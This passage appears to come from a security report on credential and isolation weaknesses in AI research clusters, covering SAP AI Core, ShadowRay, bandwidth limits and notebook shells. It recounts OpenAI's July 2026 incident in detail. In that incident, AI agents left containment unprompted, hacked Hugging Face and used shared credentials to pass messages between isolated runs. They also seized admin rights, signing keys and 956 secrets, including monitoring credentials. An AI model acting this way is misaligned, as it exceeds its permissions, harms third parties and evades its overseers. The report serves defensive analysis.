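*SAPwned*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 17 July 2024, describes one such job from start to finish. SAP, the German business software company, runs AI Core, a service where customers train and run models on shared infrastructure. Wiz's researchers signed in as ordinary customers with basic permissions and submitted a regular training job, and the platform ran their code in a pod.

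The job had very little formal access. SAP's checks blocked dangerous settings, such as running the container as root, the Linux account with full privileges. A proxy attached to the pod blocked most connections to the internal network. This proxy was part of Istio, software that controls traffic between services in a cluster. But SAP's checks didn't block two other settings. One exposed the proxy's access token to the researchers' code, and the other exempted the code's traffic from the proxy's rules.

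Once the researchers could reach the internal network, they found several services that required no further authentication. Wiz counts five weaknesses in all.

| Where | Type of weakness | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Job settings | Incomplete checks on what a customer may configure | The internal network and details of its configuration |
| Log service | Storage keys visible in its configuration | Logs from SAP's services and customers' pods |
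| Six file shares | No authentication | Customers' code and training data, to read or change |
| Installation server, read requests | No authentication | Keys to SAP's internal stores of container images and software builds |
| Installation server, write requests | No authentication | Administrator rights over the whole cluster |

The installation server was Tiller, part of an older version of Helm, which installs software on Kubernetes clusters. Tiller had permission to install anything on the cluster, and it installed packages for any caller that could connect to it. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, since the researchers named a package and Tiller installed it with its own rights. Their package started a pod with full administrator rights.

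Those rights covered the secrets customers had stored so their jobs could reach data elsewhere. Wiz tested this on its own account and retrieved its keys for AWS, SAP's HANA database service and Docker Hub, a registry of container images, all in plain text. An attacker could have read other customers' keys in the same way and used them to reach data outside AI Core. The researchers also found a key that gave read and write access to SAP's container images in Google's registry, so an attacker might have planted code that SAP would later run.

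Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed one vulnerability on 16 February and replaced the affected secrets, but Wiz bypassed that fix twelve days later with two new vulnerabilities. SAP had fixed all the reported vulnerabilities by 15 May, 111 days after the first report. Wiz says the research compromised no customer data.

Wiz's main lesson is that the internal services relied on a network that was "perceived as trusted". If they had required authentication, Wiz argues, escaping the proxy would have been a minor security incident rather than a takeover of the service. That seems right for most of the attack chain, because the file shares and the installation server would have refused the researchers' requests. Wiz notes that both are open by default, so SAP's operators would have had to restrict access deliberately.

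Wiz sells cloud security, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the vulnerabilities, but SAP acknowledged and fixed them. It is less clear how far the case applies to an AI developer's own cluster. Kovacs points out in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access* that an attacker needed basic permissions on SAP's platform. Every researcher who can launch jobs has the equivalent on an internal cluster. A developer has less reason to expect a hostile job from its own staff than SAP has to expect one from a stranger, but it may therefore have done less to separate jobs from internal services.

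### Ray clusters that run any code they receive

Ray is an open-source framework, developed mainly by Anyscale, that runs Python programs across many machines. Many AI developers use it for training and data processing. Its job interface accepts code over the network and runs it on the cluster. Until late 2025, the interface had no built-in way to check who sent the code.

According to Ray's *Security* page, Ray by design lets any client run arbitrary code. It is meant to run trusted code on a safe network, and operators have to enforce security outside the cluster. Ray also doesn't try to isolate jobs in the same cluster from each other, and the page tells teams that need isolation to use separate clusters. If one job on a shared Ray cluster can read a checkpoint, the cluster's operator should assume that the other jobs can too.

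The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported Ray's missing authentication as a vulnerability. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* quotes the firm's warning that someone who reached Ray on a cloud platform could obtain highly privileged cloud credentials. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.8 out of 10 but marks it as disputed.

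Anyscale disputed that the missing authentication was a vulnerability. In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), it said this was not even a bug, because Ray exists to run code that people send it. The company had not added authentication because it feared users would rely on it instead of protecting their networks. But it accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication as an extra layer of defense.

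Attackers first exploited the open clusters in September 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. Oligo, another security company, made the campaign public in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that attackers had by then compromised thousands of exposed servers and used them to mine cryptocurrency and to steal secrets and data from running AI workloads. Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool to check for open ports. Its own hosted clusters had authentication and were not affected.

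In November 2025, Oligo reported a larger campaign by different attackers, who mostly took computing power. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also used captured machines to disrupt websites and find more Ray clusters. Ray's own scheduling features let them run their code on every node of a cluster they had entered.

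Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers also stole credentials, including a password that gave full control of a company's production database. Compromised machines also held cloud credentials, source code and proprietary models. One was connected to a network folder containing a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's code, models and datasets. Oligo says the attackers could have stolen the models but doesn't document that they did.

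Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in its original research. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only part of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. Oligo sells a product that detects these attacks.

Anyscale is right that authentication alone can't make a cluster safe, but a warning in the documentation didn't keep users from exposing their servers. There was no patched version to install, so each user had to find and fix the problem, as with Google's broad defaults.

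Anyscale has since changed its approach, announcing a built-in check that every request carries the cluster's token (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). The check arrived in version 2.52.0 but was off by default, and VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, listed that default as a separate vulnerability. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the check on for single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 extends it to all clusters.

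The token blocks outsiders, but all nodes and users of a cluster share it, so it can't be used to tell which researcher submitted a job or to limit what that researcher's code may read. It also doesn't expire. For Ray on Kubernetes, Anyscale has added support for network rules and for authentication based on Kubernetes' own permissions, which can distinguish between users.

A firewall at the edge of the network would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns, which came from the internet, but it would not stop a job already inside. Saglam (2026) writes in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that every host and service within Ray's network boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". A malicious package in a low-privilege evaluation job could therefore submit code to an unprotected Ray cluster on the same network and use that cluster's permissions. If the cluster trains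 frontier models, those permissions probably include reading the checkpoints.

An outsider can even cross this boundary through a developer's laptop. Saglam's post is about a separate flaw, fixed in Ray 2.52.0, that let a malicious web page run commands on a visitor's machine if Ray was running there. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2026.

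### Controlling what leaves the cluster

Authentication on internal services limits what a job can read, and egress controls limit where it can send that data. The usual design blocks outgoing connections by default and allows only the few destinations that research needs, such as a package registry or a storage service. Jobs connect through a gateway, which checks each destination against this allowlist and records the attempt. OpenAI described an allowlist of this kind in 2024.

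Such a rule would have disrupted much of ShadowRay 2.0, because the attackers' programs had to contact mining services and remote control servers, which no research team would have had reason to approve. However, the programs also downloaded updates from GitLab and later from GitHub, and many research clusters need access to at least one of these code-sharing sites.

Approving a site for network access usually approves every account on it, including one an attacker has just opened. In one case, GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and they were using GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. A developer can avoid relying on the sites' enforcement by copying the code it needs to an internal server and approving only that server.

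A job that can't reach the internet directly may still be able to reach a shared service that can, such as an experiment tracker, a log service or a package server. If that service stores the job's data somewhere outsiders can read, or forwards the job's requests, the job has a route out of the cluster that the gateway's rules for jobs don't cover. A package service was part of the route in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

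Each shared service therefore needs its own egress rules and should do for a job only what its purpose requires. A package server, for instance, can fetch approved packages from a fixed set of registries and forward no other requests. It should also check which job is calling, because otherwise its records will show only that the package server made a connection.

Rules at the edge of the research environment don't affect traffic inside it. In SAP's case, the pod could reach the customers' files, the logs and the installation server without crossing that edge.

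### Limits on bandwidth

Some destinations have to stay open, so a developer can also limit how fast data leaves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the main published example. The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, included what the company called preliminary egress bandwidth controls on the environments that hold model weights.

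Model weights are large, so copying them over a slow connection gives a security system time to notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic expected its bandwidth limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised many of its other systems. It presented this as a goal and gave no figure for the limit.

The calculation itself is simple. If a file has S bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, the transfer takes

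t = 8S / r seconds.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and about 185 days at 1 Mbit/s. Actual transfers take somewhat longer because network protocols add their own data.

A bandwidth limit only slows a theft, so its value depends on how quickly somebody notices. If a security team takes a week to detect a transfer, a thief who uses the full 1 Mbit/s will have less than 4 percent of the file. At 100 Mbit/s, the thief would have all of it in under two days.

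The same limit gives much less protection to smaller files.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 185 days |
| The same model at 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 46 days |
| An archive the size of the one Oligo found | 240 GB | 3 minutes | 22 days |
| A fine-tuning adapter of 1 GB | 1 GB | 1 second | 2 hours |
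| An access token of 2 KB | 2 KB | less than a millisecond | 16 milliseconds |

A transfer limit based on the full-size weights leaves a gap, because developers routinely store models at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the transfer time by three quarters, usually with some loss of quality. A developer should therefore base its transfer limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

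Passwords, access tokens and short pieces of source code are too small for any practical bandwidth limit to delay. If a stolen token works from outside the research network, someone can also use it to download the weights directly from storage, bypassing the cluster's bandwidth limit. The storage service therefore needs to refuse requests from outside the network itself.

The limit also has to apply to the environment's total outbound traffic, because 100 jobs that may each send 1 Mbit/s can together send 2 TB in less than two days. But a total limit of 1 Mbit/s would let an entire research cluster send out only about 11 GB a day, and developers have legitimate reasons to move far more, such as copying a finished model to the servers that will run it. Such transfers need exceptions, and the developer has to protect each of these faster routes in some other way. Anthropic listed reducing the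 exceptions and bypasses to its security controls among its remaining tasks.

Anthropic says that limiting outbound bandwidth also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because setting even a loose limit required its staff to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. The company added that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and that bandwidth controls help it prepare for that.

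Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers threats from employees who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. When Anthropic announced the measures, it said it would keep working on threats from that group.

Inherited privilege makes this distinction hard to apply. The 585 unlisted researchers in the earlier example belong to the group that a standard like ASL-3 covers if they are classified by the access list, but to the group it leaves out if they are classified by what their jobs can read.

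## What did OpenAI's July 2026 incident show about shared job credentials?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Without being told to, the AI agents in these tests left the environment OpenAI had built to contain them, reached the public internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, took part. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, and its technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account.

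The agents also took control of a package service inside OpenAI's research environment and later of a cluster. This part of the incident is more useful for understanding job identities because the agents started with a credential that OpenAI had given to many of its research runs.

### One credential for many runs

OpenAI ran the code of each training or evaluation run in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others could browse or install software within limits. The containers installed packages through an internal service instead of contacting the public registries. OpenAI hosted this service itself, using JFrog's Artifactory software. The service could reach the internet to download packages, so the containers didn't have to.

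The containers kept the runs apart, but many runs used the same credential for the package service, so the service treated them as one user. A job often holds several credentials, one for each service it calls. Giving the job its own container does not separate it from other jobs that use the same credentials at those services.

OpenAI says the sharing was by design but does not explain why. Permission to install packages probably seemed low-risk, and one credential is easier to manage than one for every run.

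The credential let agents write files as well as install packages, although OpenAI describes it as a "reader" credential. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) mentions an upload credential "left behind" that agents used as shared memory, but does not specify whether it was the same one.

### What the shared credential made possible

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service came to carry messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. According to OpenAI, the shared credential already let the agents read and write these notes, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw.

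Agents that are stuck on a task try unwanted access paths, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal users don't. In the July evaluations, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents running the jobs can therefore use an excess permission much sooner than researchers, who might have left it unused for years.

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation combined the shared credential, which was for installing software, with a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. This gave them administrator rights over the package service, which supplied software to many research runs. They created their own accounts and could run commands under the service's identity until 4 July.

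On 9 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, an agent used another unknown flaw to replace a trusted container image in the service's cache with one it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. If one had, the agent's code would have run with that workload's permissions, much as a colleague's code can run with a job's permissions when the job loads libraries from a shared folder.

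OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation. On-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop it. The agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage on 4 July, and responders found the unauthorized administrator account the next day.

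### Tracing an action to a run

The package service's own records must have identified only the shared credential, not the run that used it, though OpenAI does not say that this made its investigation harder. If 2,000 runs used the credential in a day, any of them could have been responsible for an unwanted file, and investigators would need other evidence, such as network addresses or the agents' transcripts, to narrow them down. The responders did trace the June activity to a particular evaluation, so such evidence existed, but one evaluation can include thousands of runs.

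In an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied a later message board that about 1,200 agents used in July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential by then, but the agents were posting through requests that carried no credential, so it was still hard to tell which agent had posted a message. To link messages to agents, the reviewers searched roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They also had to estimate when each action took place, because OpenAI said it could not recover the exact times within the available time and computing budget.

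A shared credential is also hard to revoke. If a security team disables it to stop one run, every other run that needs the package service stops working too. A separate credential for each run would let the team cut off only the run it suspects.

### From the package service to the cluster

On 13 July, agents took over the rebuilt package service through another unknown flaw and obtained its signing key. The service uses this key to mark tokens as genuine, so anyone who has it can keep making valid administrator tokens, even if each one expires quickly.

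The agents left the key material in a part of the service that anyone could read without a credential. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found it and used it to make themselves administrators too, without repeating the earlier run's attack.

The same day, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape the package service's container and take full control of the node it ran on. They then gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. OpenAI reports that the agents also obtained tokens for its cloud secrets manager, its cloud identity system and the platform that builds and tests software for the research environment.

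The agents used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including master keys for the package service and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In its timeline, OpenAI places this at 14:43 UTC, more than an hour before the agents gained control of the node at 15:59, so they may not have needed control of the whole cluster to read the secrets.

The technical report does not explain why access to one service gave the agents so much further access. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, quotes a fuller explanation from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The speakers said the agents had obtained cloud credentials from the metadata service and had exploited "over-permissioning of specific service accounts". In the earlier formula, the cloud credentials belong to N(n), the node's permissions, and the service accounts' permissions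 belong to A(j), the permissions of the accounts that programs run under. A package service has to fetch, store and deliver packages, none of which should require administrator rights over a cluster. But OpenAI has not published the permissions of the accounts involved, so outsiders can't tell which permissions were excessive.

The agents also used the stolen access to create public load balancers, which direct internet traffic to internal machines. OpenAI says these may have exposed a limited part of the research platform. An egress rule gives little protection against a job that has permission to change the network.

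At Hugging Face, agents obtained a node's temporary credentials but could read only information about that node and its pod. Kubernetes refused their requests for secrets, so the credentials' narrow permissions limited the damage even though the agents had already broken in. In another case, a service account could read a secret belonging to an access-management tool, and that secret gave the agents an administrator's view of a cluster.

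Identity records helped OpenAI detect the problem. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests from the package service's cloud roles. These requests were probably easier to notice because the roles belonged to one service with a fairly predictable job. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert, when the agents had already read the secrets.

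OpenAI does not report that the agents reached any model weights. It also does not say whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to the storage where it keeps the weights.

### What OpenAI changed in July

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 to 6 July | OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make to the package service. |
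| From 20 July | It required virtual-machine sandboxes for all workloads on the research platform, first blocked and then removed the package service, and initially denied all outbound network access. |
| By 23 July | It shut down workloads using the research model's family and locked down the weights. |
| 25 July | It stopped all training and use of the research model, and of models derived from it. |
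| 29 July | It found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. |

The first set of changes held for about two days. OpenAI brought the rebuilt package service online early on 6 July and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July. They also created a new message board that day, this time using requests that needed no credential, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Removing the credential had reduced A(j), but the agents could still use whatever the service offered to callers without one, which is V(j) in the earlier formula.

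The changes from 20 July were much broader. A virtual-machine sandbox gives a workload its own operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the node. Removing the package service closed the route through it. OpenAI also added controls against creating internet-facing load balancers and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began re-encrypting them with new keys. It does not say whether it has finished. A stolen old key would not open the re-encrypted files, but the new keys can't protect a copy that somebody has already decrypted. The extra checkpoint turned up six days after the initial lockdown, which suggests OpenAI did not have a complete list of the family's checkpoints when it started.

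### The August requirements

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, set out stronger requirements for frontier research. Workloads that run model-written or other untrusted code now need stronger isolation, as does software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes. OpenAI said it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges, and designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

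OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that date. Many workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model, remained paused until OpenAI could move them to environments that met the new requirements, starting with safety and alignment work.

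Holding workloads until they meet a standard is close to the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. It also forces a team to learn what each workload needs, because one with an unknown dependency will fail when the team moves it.

The shared credential was only one reason for these measures. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. The pause is therefore poor evidence of how much fixing a shared credential disrupts training.

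OpenAI's published changes also leave open whether each job now has its own identity. Reducing standing privileges could mean issuing short-lived credentials to each job or removing permissions from accounts that many jobs still share.

### What narrower credentials would have prevented

If each run had had its own credential, limited to downloading packages, agents could not have written files for one another, which would probably have prevented the message board in its original form. Separate credentials would also have linked each request to a run. Narrower service accounts would have mattered most on 19 July, when control of the package service led to control of the cluster and access to hundreds of secrets.

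The July message board would have been harder to prevent. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post to it with only the permissions needed to install packages, and that Artifactory does not keep different users' activity separate. Even if each run had had its own narrowly limited credential, agents could still have seen traces of activity in other runs. OpenAI would have needed separate package caches, or a simpler service with no place to leave messages.

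Narrow credentials would also have given little protection against some of the software flaws. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw that turned ordinary access into administrator access, and an ordinary credential belonging to a single run might have worked just as well. Between then and 13 July, agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the package service.

Some flaws can be exploited with little or no access. *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes an Artifactory flaw that let any authenticated user make the service send requests to arbitrary destinations. If a repository allowed anonymous access, the caller didn't need an account. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026) describes another flaw, which could give a token to a caller without credentials even when administrators had turned off anonymous access. INCIBE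 does not link either entry to OpenAI's incident.

JFrog argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells the software. Fast patching would have helped with the Linux flaw, which was already public, but it can't stop the first use of a previously unknown flaw. New flaws also keep appearing. The Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), a Canadian government notice updated on 11 September, relays reports that attackers were exploiting another Artifactory flaw, with no stated connection to OpenAI.

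OpenAI's package service became a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because agents that could direct its requests could use its internet access. A developer should therefore assume that a job may take over any service it can reach, and limit the service's own permissions accordingly.

Jobs can also combine their credentials. Agents posted credentials they had found on the message board, where agents in other runs picked them up. If k jobs can exchange usable credentials, each of them can reach

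A(j₁) ∪ A(j₂) ∪ … ∪ A(jₖ).

Giving 100 jobs narrow credentials may therefore still give all 100 broad access. Binding each credential to its own environment, as Google does with its agent identities, would make the posted copies useless. Even then, one agent can ask another to use a credential on its behalf, unless the developer also closes the channels between them.

Some researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (1 September 2026).

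### What outsiders could check

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge the incident. But the company has published details that reflect badly on it, including the missed warnings and the stolen secrets.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

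Their review covers very little of the evidence about credentials. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later, after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads. Their scope excluded the events of 19 July, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's fixes. They had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They could confirm how agents used the package service to communicate, but not how the shared credential led to administrator rights in June or which accounts had too many permissions in July.

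Other companies can support parts of this account. JFrog confirmed that OpenAI's models had found previously unknown flaws in its product, and released fixes. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of what the models did inside its network, but the technical report does not separate CrowdStrike's conclusions from OpenAI's own.

Legal investigations may produce more evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents.

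## Why do notebooks and shells on a cluster carry more risk than batch jobs?

A batch job runs from start to finish without anyone typing commands. Researchers also work on clusters interactively, running a command, looking at the result and then deciding what to run next. An interactive session may use the same identity as a batch job, but it usually stays open much longer, and nobody can list in advance what it will do.

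### The tools researchers use

A notebook is a document in which a researcher runs code in small pieces and sees each result below its code. A hosted notebook runs on a cluster or cloud machine and appears in her browser. With a remote editor, she types on her laptop while the files and programs stay on the cluster. Many clusters also have a login node, a shared machine where people prepare files and submit jobs.

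Researchers can also open a shell, or command prompt, inside a running job. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell*, a shell in a Vertex AI training job uses the service account that runs the training code. Someone who opens a shell in a colleague's job may therefore run commands under an identity she couldn't use for her own jobs. In the earlier formula, J(p) has to include the identity of every job in which person p can open a shell.

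Google limits this for training jobs. The submitter has to enable shells when creating the job. Google then in effect treats opening a shell like launching a job, since anyone who opens one needs permission to create, view and cancel custom jobs. If the job uses a custom service account, they also need "actAs" permission for that account.

Customers can also put a project inside a network perimeter, which stops a shell there from reaching the public internet or Google Cloud resources outside the perimeter. But customers have to add Google's notebook service to the perimeter separately, or people can still open the shells from machines outside it.

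### Why sessions get broad access and stay open

A researcher working in a notebook often can't say in advance which files she will need, because her next step depends on the last result, whereas the submitter of a batch job usually can. She may notice something odd in one dataset and want to compare it with three others. If she had to request access to every new file, she could spend an afternoon waiting, so administrators tend to give her access at the start to everything she might need.

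Sessions stay open mainly because restarting them is slow. Closing a notebook's program discards the data and models in its memory, and on a busy cluster the researcher may have to wait for another GPU. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a Ray cluster takes 10 to 20 minutes to start. Google Cloud suggests that a long-running cluster may suit customers whose jobs take less time than start-up. Its *Delete the Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* tells customers to delete a cluster when they finish developing an application, but the reason it gives is to avoid unnecessary billing.

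Long sessions can also miss security updates. Google doesn't automatically upgrade existing Ray clusters, because that could interrupt running work, and it recommends that customers recreate them at least every 30 days. A machine that has gone weeks without updates is more likely to have a publicly known flaw, like the Linux one that OpenAI's agents used to escape a container in July 2026.

### A notebook left running for 30 days

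In a hypothetical example, a researcher opens a notebook that can read a frontier checkpoint and leaves it running for 30 days. The job that needs the checkpoint takes 4 hours. For the other 716 hours, the notebook has a standing privilege, which is access the work doesn't require.

If an intruder takes over the researcher's laptop at a random moment that month, they can use the open notebook immediately, but the chance that a single 4-hour job is running is about 0.6 percent. With 200 such researchers, 200 notebooks would have access at any time, compared with an average of about one batch job. Batch jobs lose this advantage if the intruder can submit a new one from the same laptop, so launching a job with checkpoint access should require a fresh login or approval.

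The ratio of 180 to 1 matters less for a malicious package inside the 4-hour job, because the package already has access and could copy the 2 TB checkpoint from the earlier example well within that time over a fast connection. Session length matters more when the developer also limits bandwidth. At 100 Mbit/s, code in the job could send out 180 GB, or 9 percent of the file, while code in the notebook could send the whole file in less than two days, with about four weeks of the session left.

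### What XM Cyber found on Vertex AI

In January 2026, XM Cyber researchers Shparaga and Hasson reported in *Double Agent* that a shell on customers' Ray clusters on Google's Vertex AI required much less permission than a shell in a training job. They found that Google automatically attached the Custom Code Service Agent, the broad account that runs training jobs by default, to a cluster's head node, which coordinates the other machines.

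An attacker needed only two permissions, to list the project's clusters and to view their details. Both belong to the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is nominally read-only, but Google's console gave anyone with them a link to a root shell on the head node. From there, the attacker could get the service agent's token and use it to read and write data in storage buckets, logs and BigQuery.

A manager with the Viewer role, who had no permission to launch a training job, could therefore have copied or overwritten a checkpoint in the project's storage. The manager could have done this without exploiting a software bug or bringing in malicious code, because permission to view a cluster included the ability to run commands on it.

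The service agent's role also includes permission to obtain other accounts' tokens, but Shparaga and Hasson found that the token's scopes blocked such requests. Their test was on Ray clusters, so it doesn't establish that a token from an ordinary training job has the same limits.

They also found that someone with permission to update an existing agent in Agent Engine could add code to one of its tools. When the attacker or a legitimate user next used the tool, the code ran under the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. Unit 42 also demonstrated that this default account has broad read access, which the attacker could gain without any storage permissions.

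Few administrators would expect permission to view a cluster to give someone a root shell, though they might expect permission to update an agent to let someone change its code. Google Cloud now notes in its list of roles that permission to create an agent implies read access to the project's stored objects, but the note doesn't mention permission to update one.

Shparaga and Hasson call both cases confused deputy attacks. The Ray case fits Hardy's description only loosely, because the user takes over the service agent's account rather than misdirecting a program that uses it. XM Cyber, which sells software for finding such routes, doesn't report that anyone used either one against a customer.

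### Google's reply and what has changed since

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Google was more willing to make changes in 2024, when Unit 42 reported the ModeLeak findings.

Google's later documentation doesn't make clear whether a Viewer can still open the Ray shell. In June 2026, its guide to creating Ray clusters said, in describing the public endpoint that programs connect to, that only people with at least the platform's user role could access a cluster. That would seem to exclude Viewers, but the guide doesn't say whether the rule also applies to the shell. The July 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Monitor your Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* still directs users to the head node's shell and states no additional permission for it. Google Cloud's *Vertex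 AI release notes* contain no entry about the shell between 30 June and 28 September 2026.

So the behavior may well be unchanged. Customers can check by seeing what an account with only the Viewer role can open in their own project.

Google's reply is hard to reconcile with its stricter rule for training jobs. An administrator who has read that rule could reasonably expect the Ray shell to follow it. In 2025, Google Cloud advised customers to use the Ray shell only for debugging and other advanced tasks, but this advice doesn't restrict anyone with the link.

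Customers can reduce the risk themselves. XM Cyber recommends limiting the two viewing permissions to people who need computing access, and tightly restricting permission to update agents. Since customers can't edit the standard Viewer role, they have to write a custom role without those permissions. Google Cloud recommends custom roles anyway, because its predefined ones often contain more permissions than people need. Customers can also attach their own service account to a Ray cluster, so that anyone who opens the shell gets fewer permissions.

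### Why researchers want live access

Researchers have good reasons to want a shell in a running job. A large training run can stall without an error or slow down because of one faulty GPU among thousands, and much of the evidence exists only while the job is running. On Vertex AI, the shell closes when the job ends and any files created in the container disappear, so Google Cloud shows how to keep a failed job running for at least an hour. Valohai, a machine-learning platform, gives similar instructions for inspecting a job after its training script fails. Ray's Kubernetes documentation lists opening a shell in a container as a way to check its logs.

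Some faults never appear in a smaller test. A bug that takes six days to appear on 4,000 GPUs may not show up in ten minutes on eight. Waiting for permission to open a shell is also expensive. If each GPU costs $2 an hour, a stalled run of that size would waste $8,000 an hour, so a three-hour wait would cost $24,000.

Live shell access to a frontier run is risky even when access to stored files is restricted, because the processes being inspected have the weights in memory. In a large run, each node usually holds only part of the model, so one node's memory gives an incomplete copy. But the shell also runs under the job's identity, which can normally read the complete checkpoint from storage.

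A platform team can reduce the need for shells by collecting diagnostic data automatically. A tool such as py-spy can examine a running Python program without modifying it. If the platform ran such a tool whenever a job stalled and saved the results, researchers could often find the cause without logging in. They would still need a shell for problems the platform team hadn't anticipated.

### Remedies and their costs

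One remedy is to run interactive sessions under the researcher's own account instead of a shared job identity. Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行访问权限控制*, a guide to its Colab Enterprise notebooks, describes an option that gives a notebook the same access as its user. In September 2026, Google added a similar option for scheduled notebook runs in Workbench. The notebook then no longer inherits the job identity's privileges, but the researcher's own access may be broad. If one of the 15 people on the frontier access list in the earlier example opens such a notebook, any package in it can read the checkpoints. A scheduled run can also fail partway through if the user's credentials stop working.

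It would be safer to run interactive work under a separate account with fewer permissions than either the researcher's own account or the one for batch jobs. Researchers would run into more permission errors, and somebody would have to handle their requests for access. The developer also needs to check where the notebook can send code. Google Cloud's *Develop an application on the Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes how to connect a hosted notebook to a running Ray cluster. Code that the notebook sends to the cluster can then use the cluster's account, so restricting the notebook's account offers little protection if the cluster's account has broad permissions.

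Some services let administrators disable the terminal. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting Agent Platform Workbench* notes that if an instance is created without terminal access, users can't turn it on later. Disabling the terminal makes casual use of a shell harder, but code in a notebook can still start other programs.

Automatic shutdown closes idle sessions, so researchers lose whatever they had in memory and have to reload it, which may take a long time for a large model. A shutdown tool that checks only for typing may also stop a long calculation that is still running.

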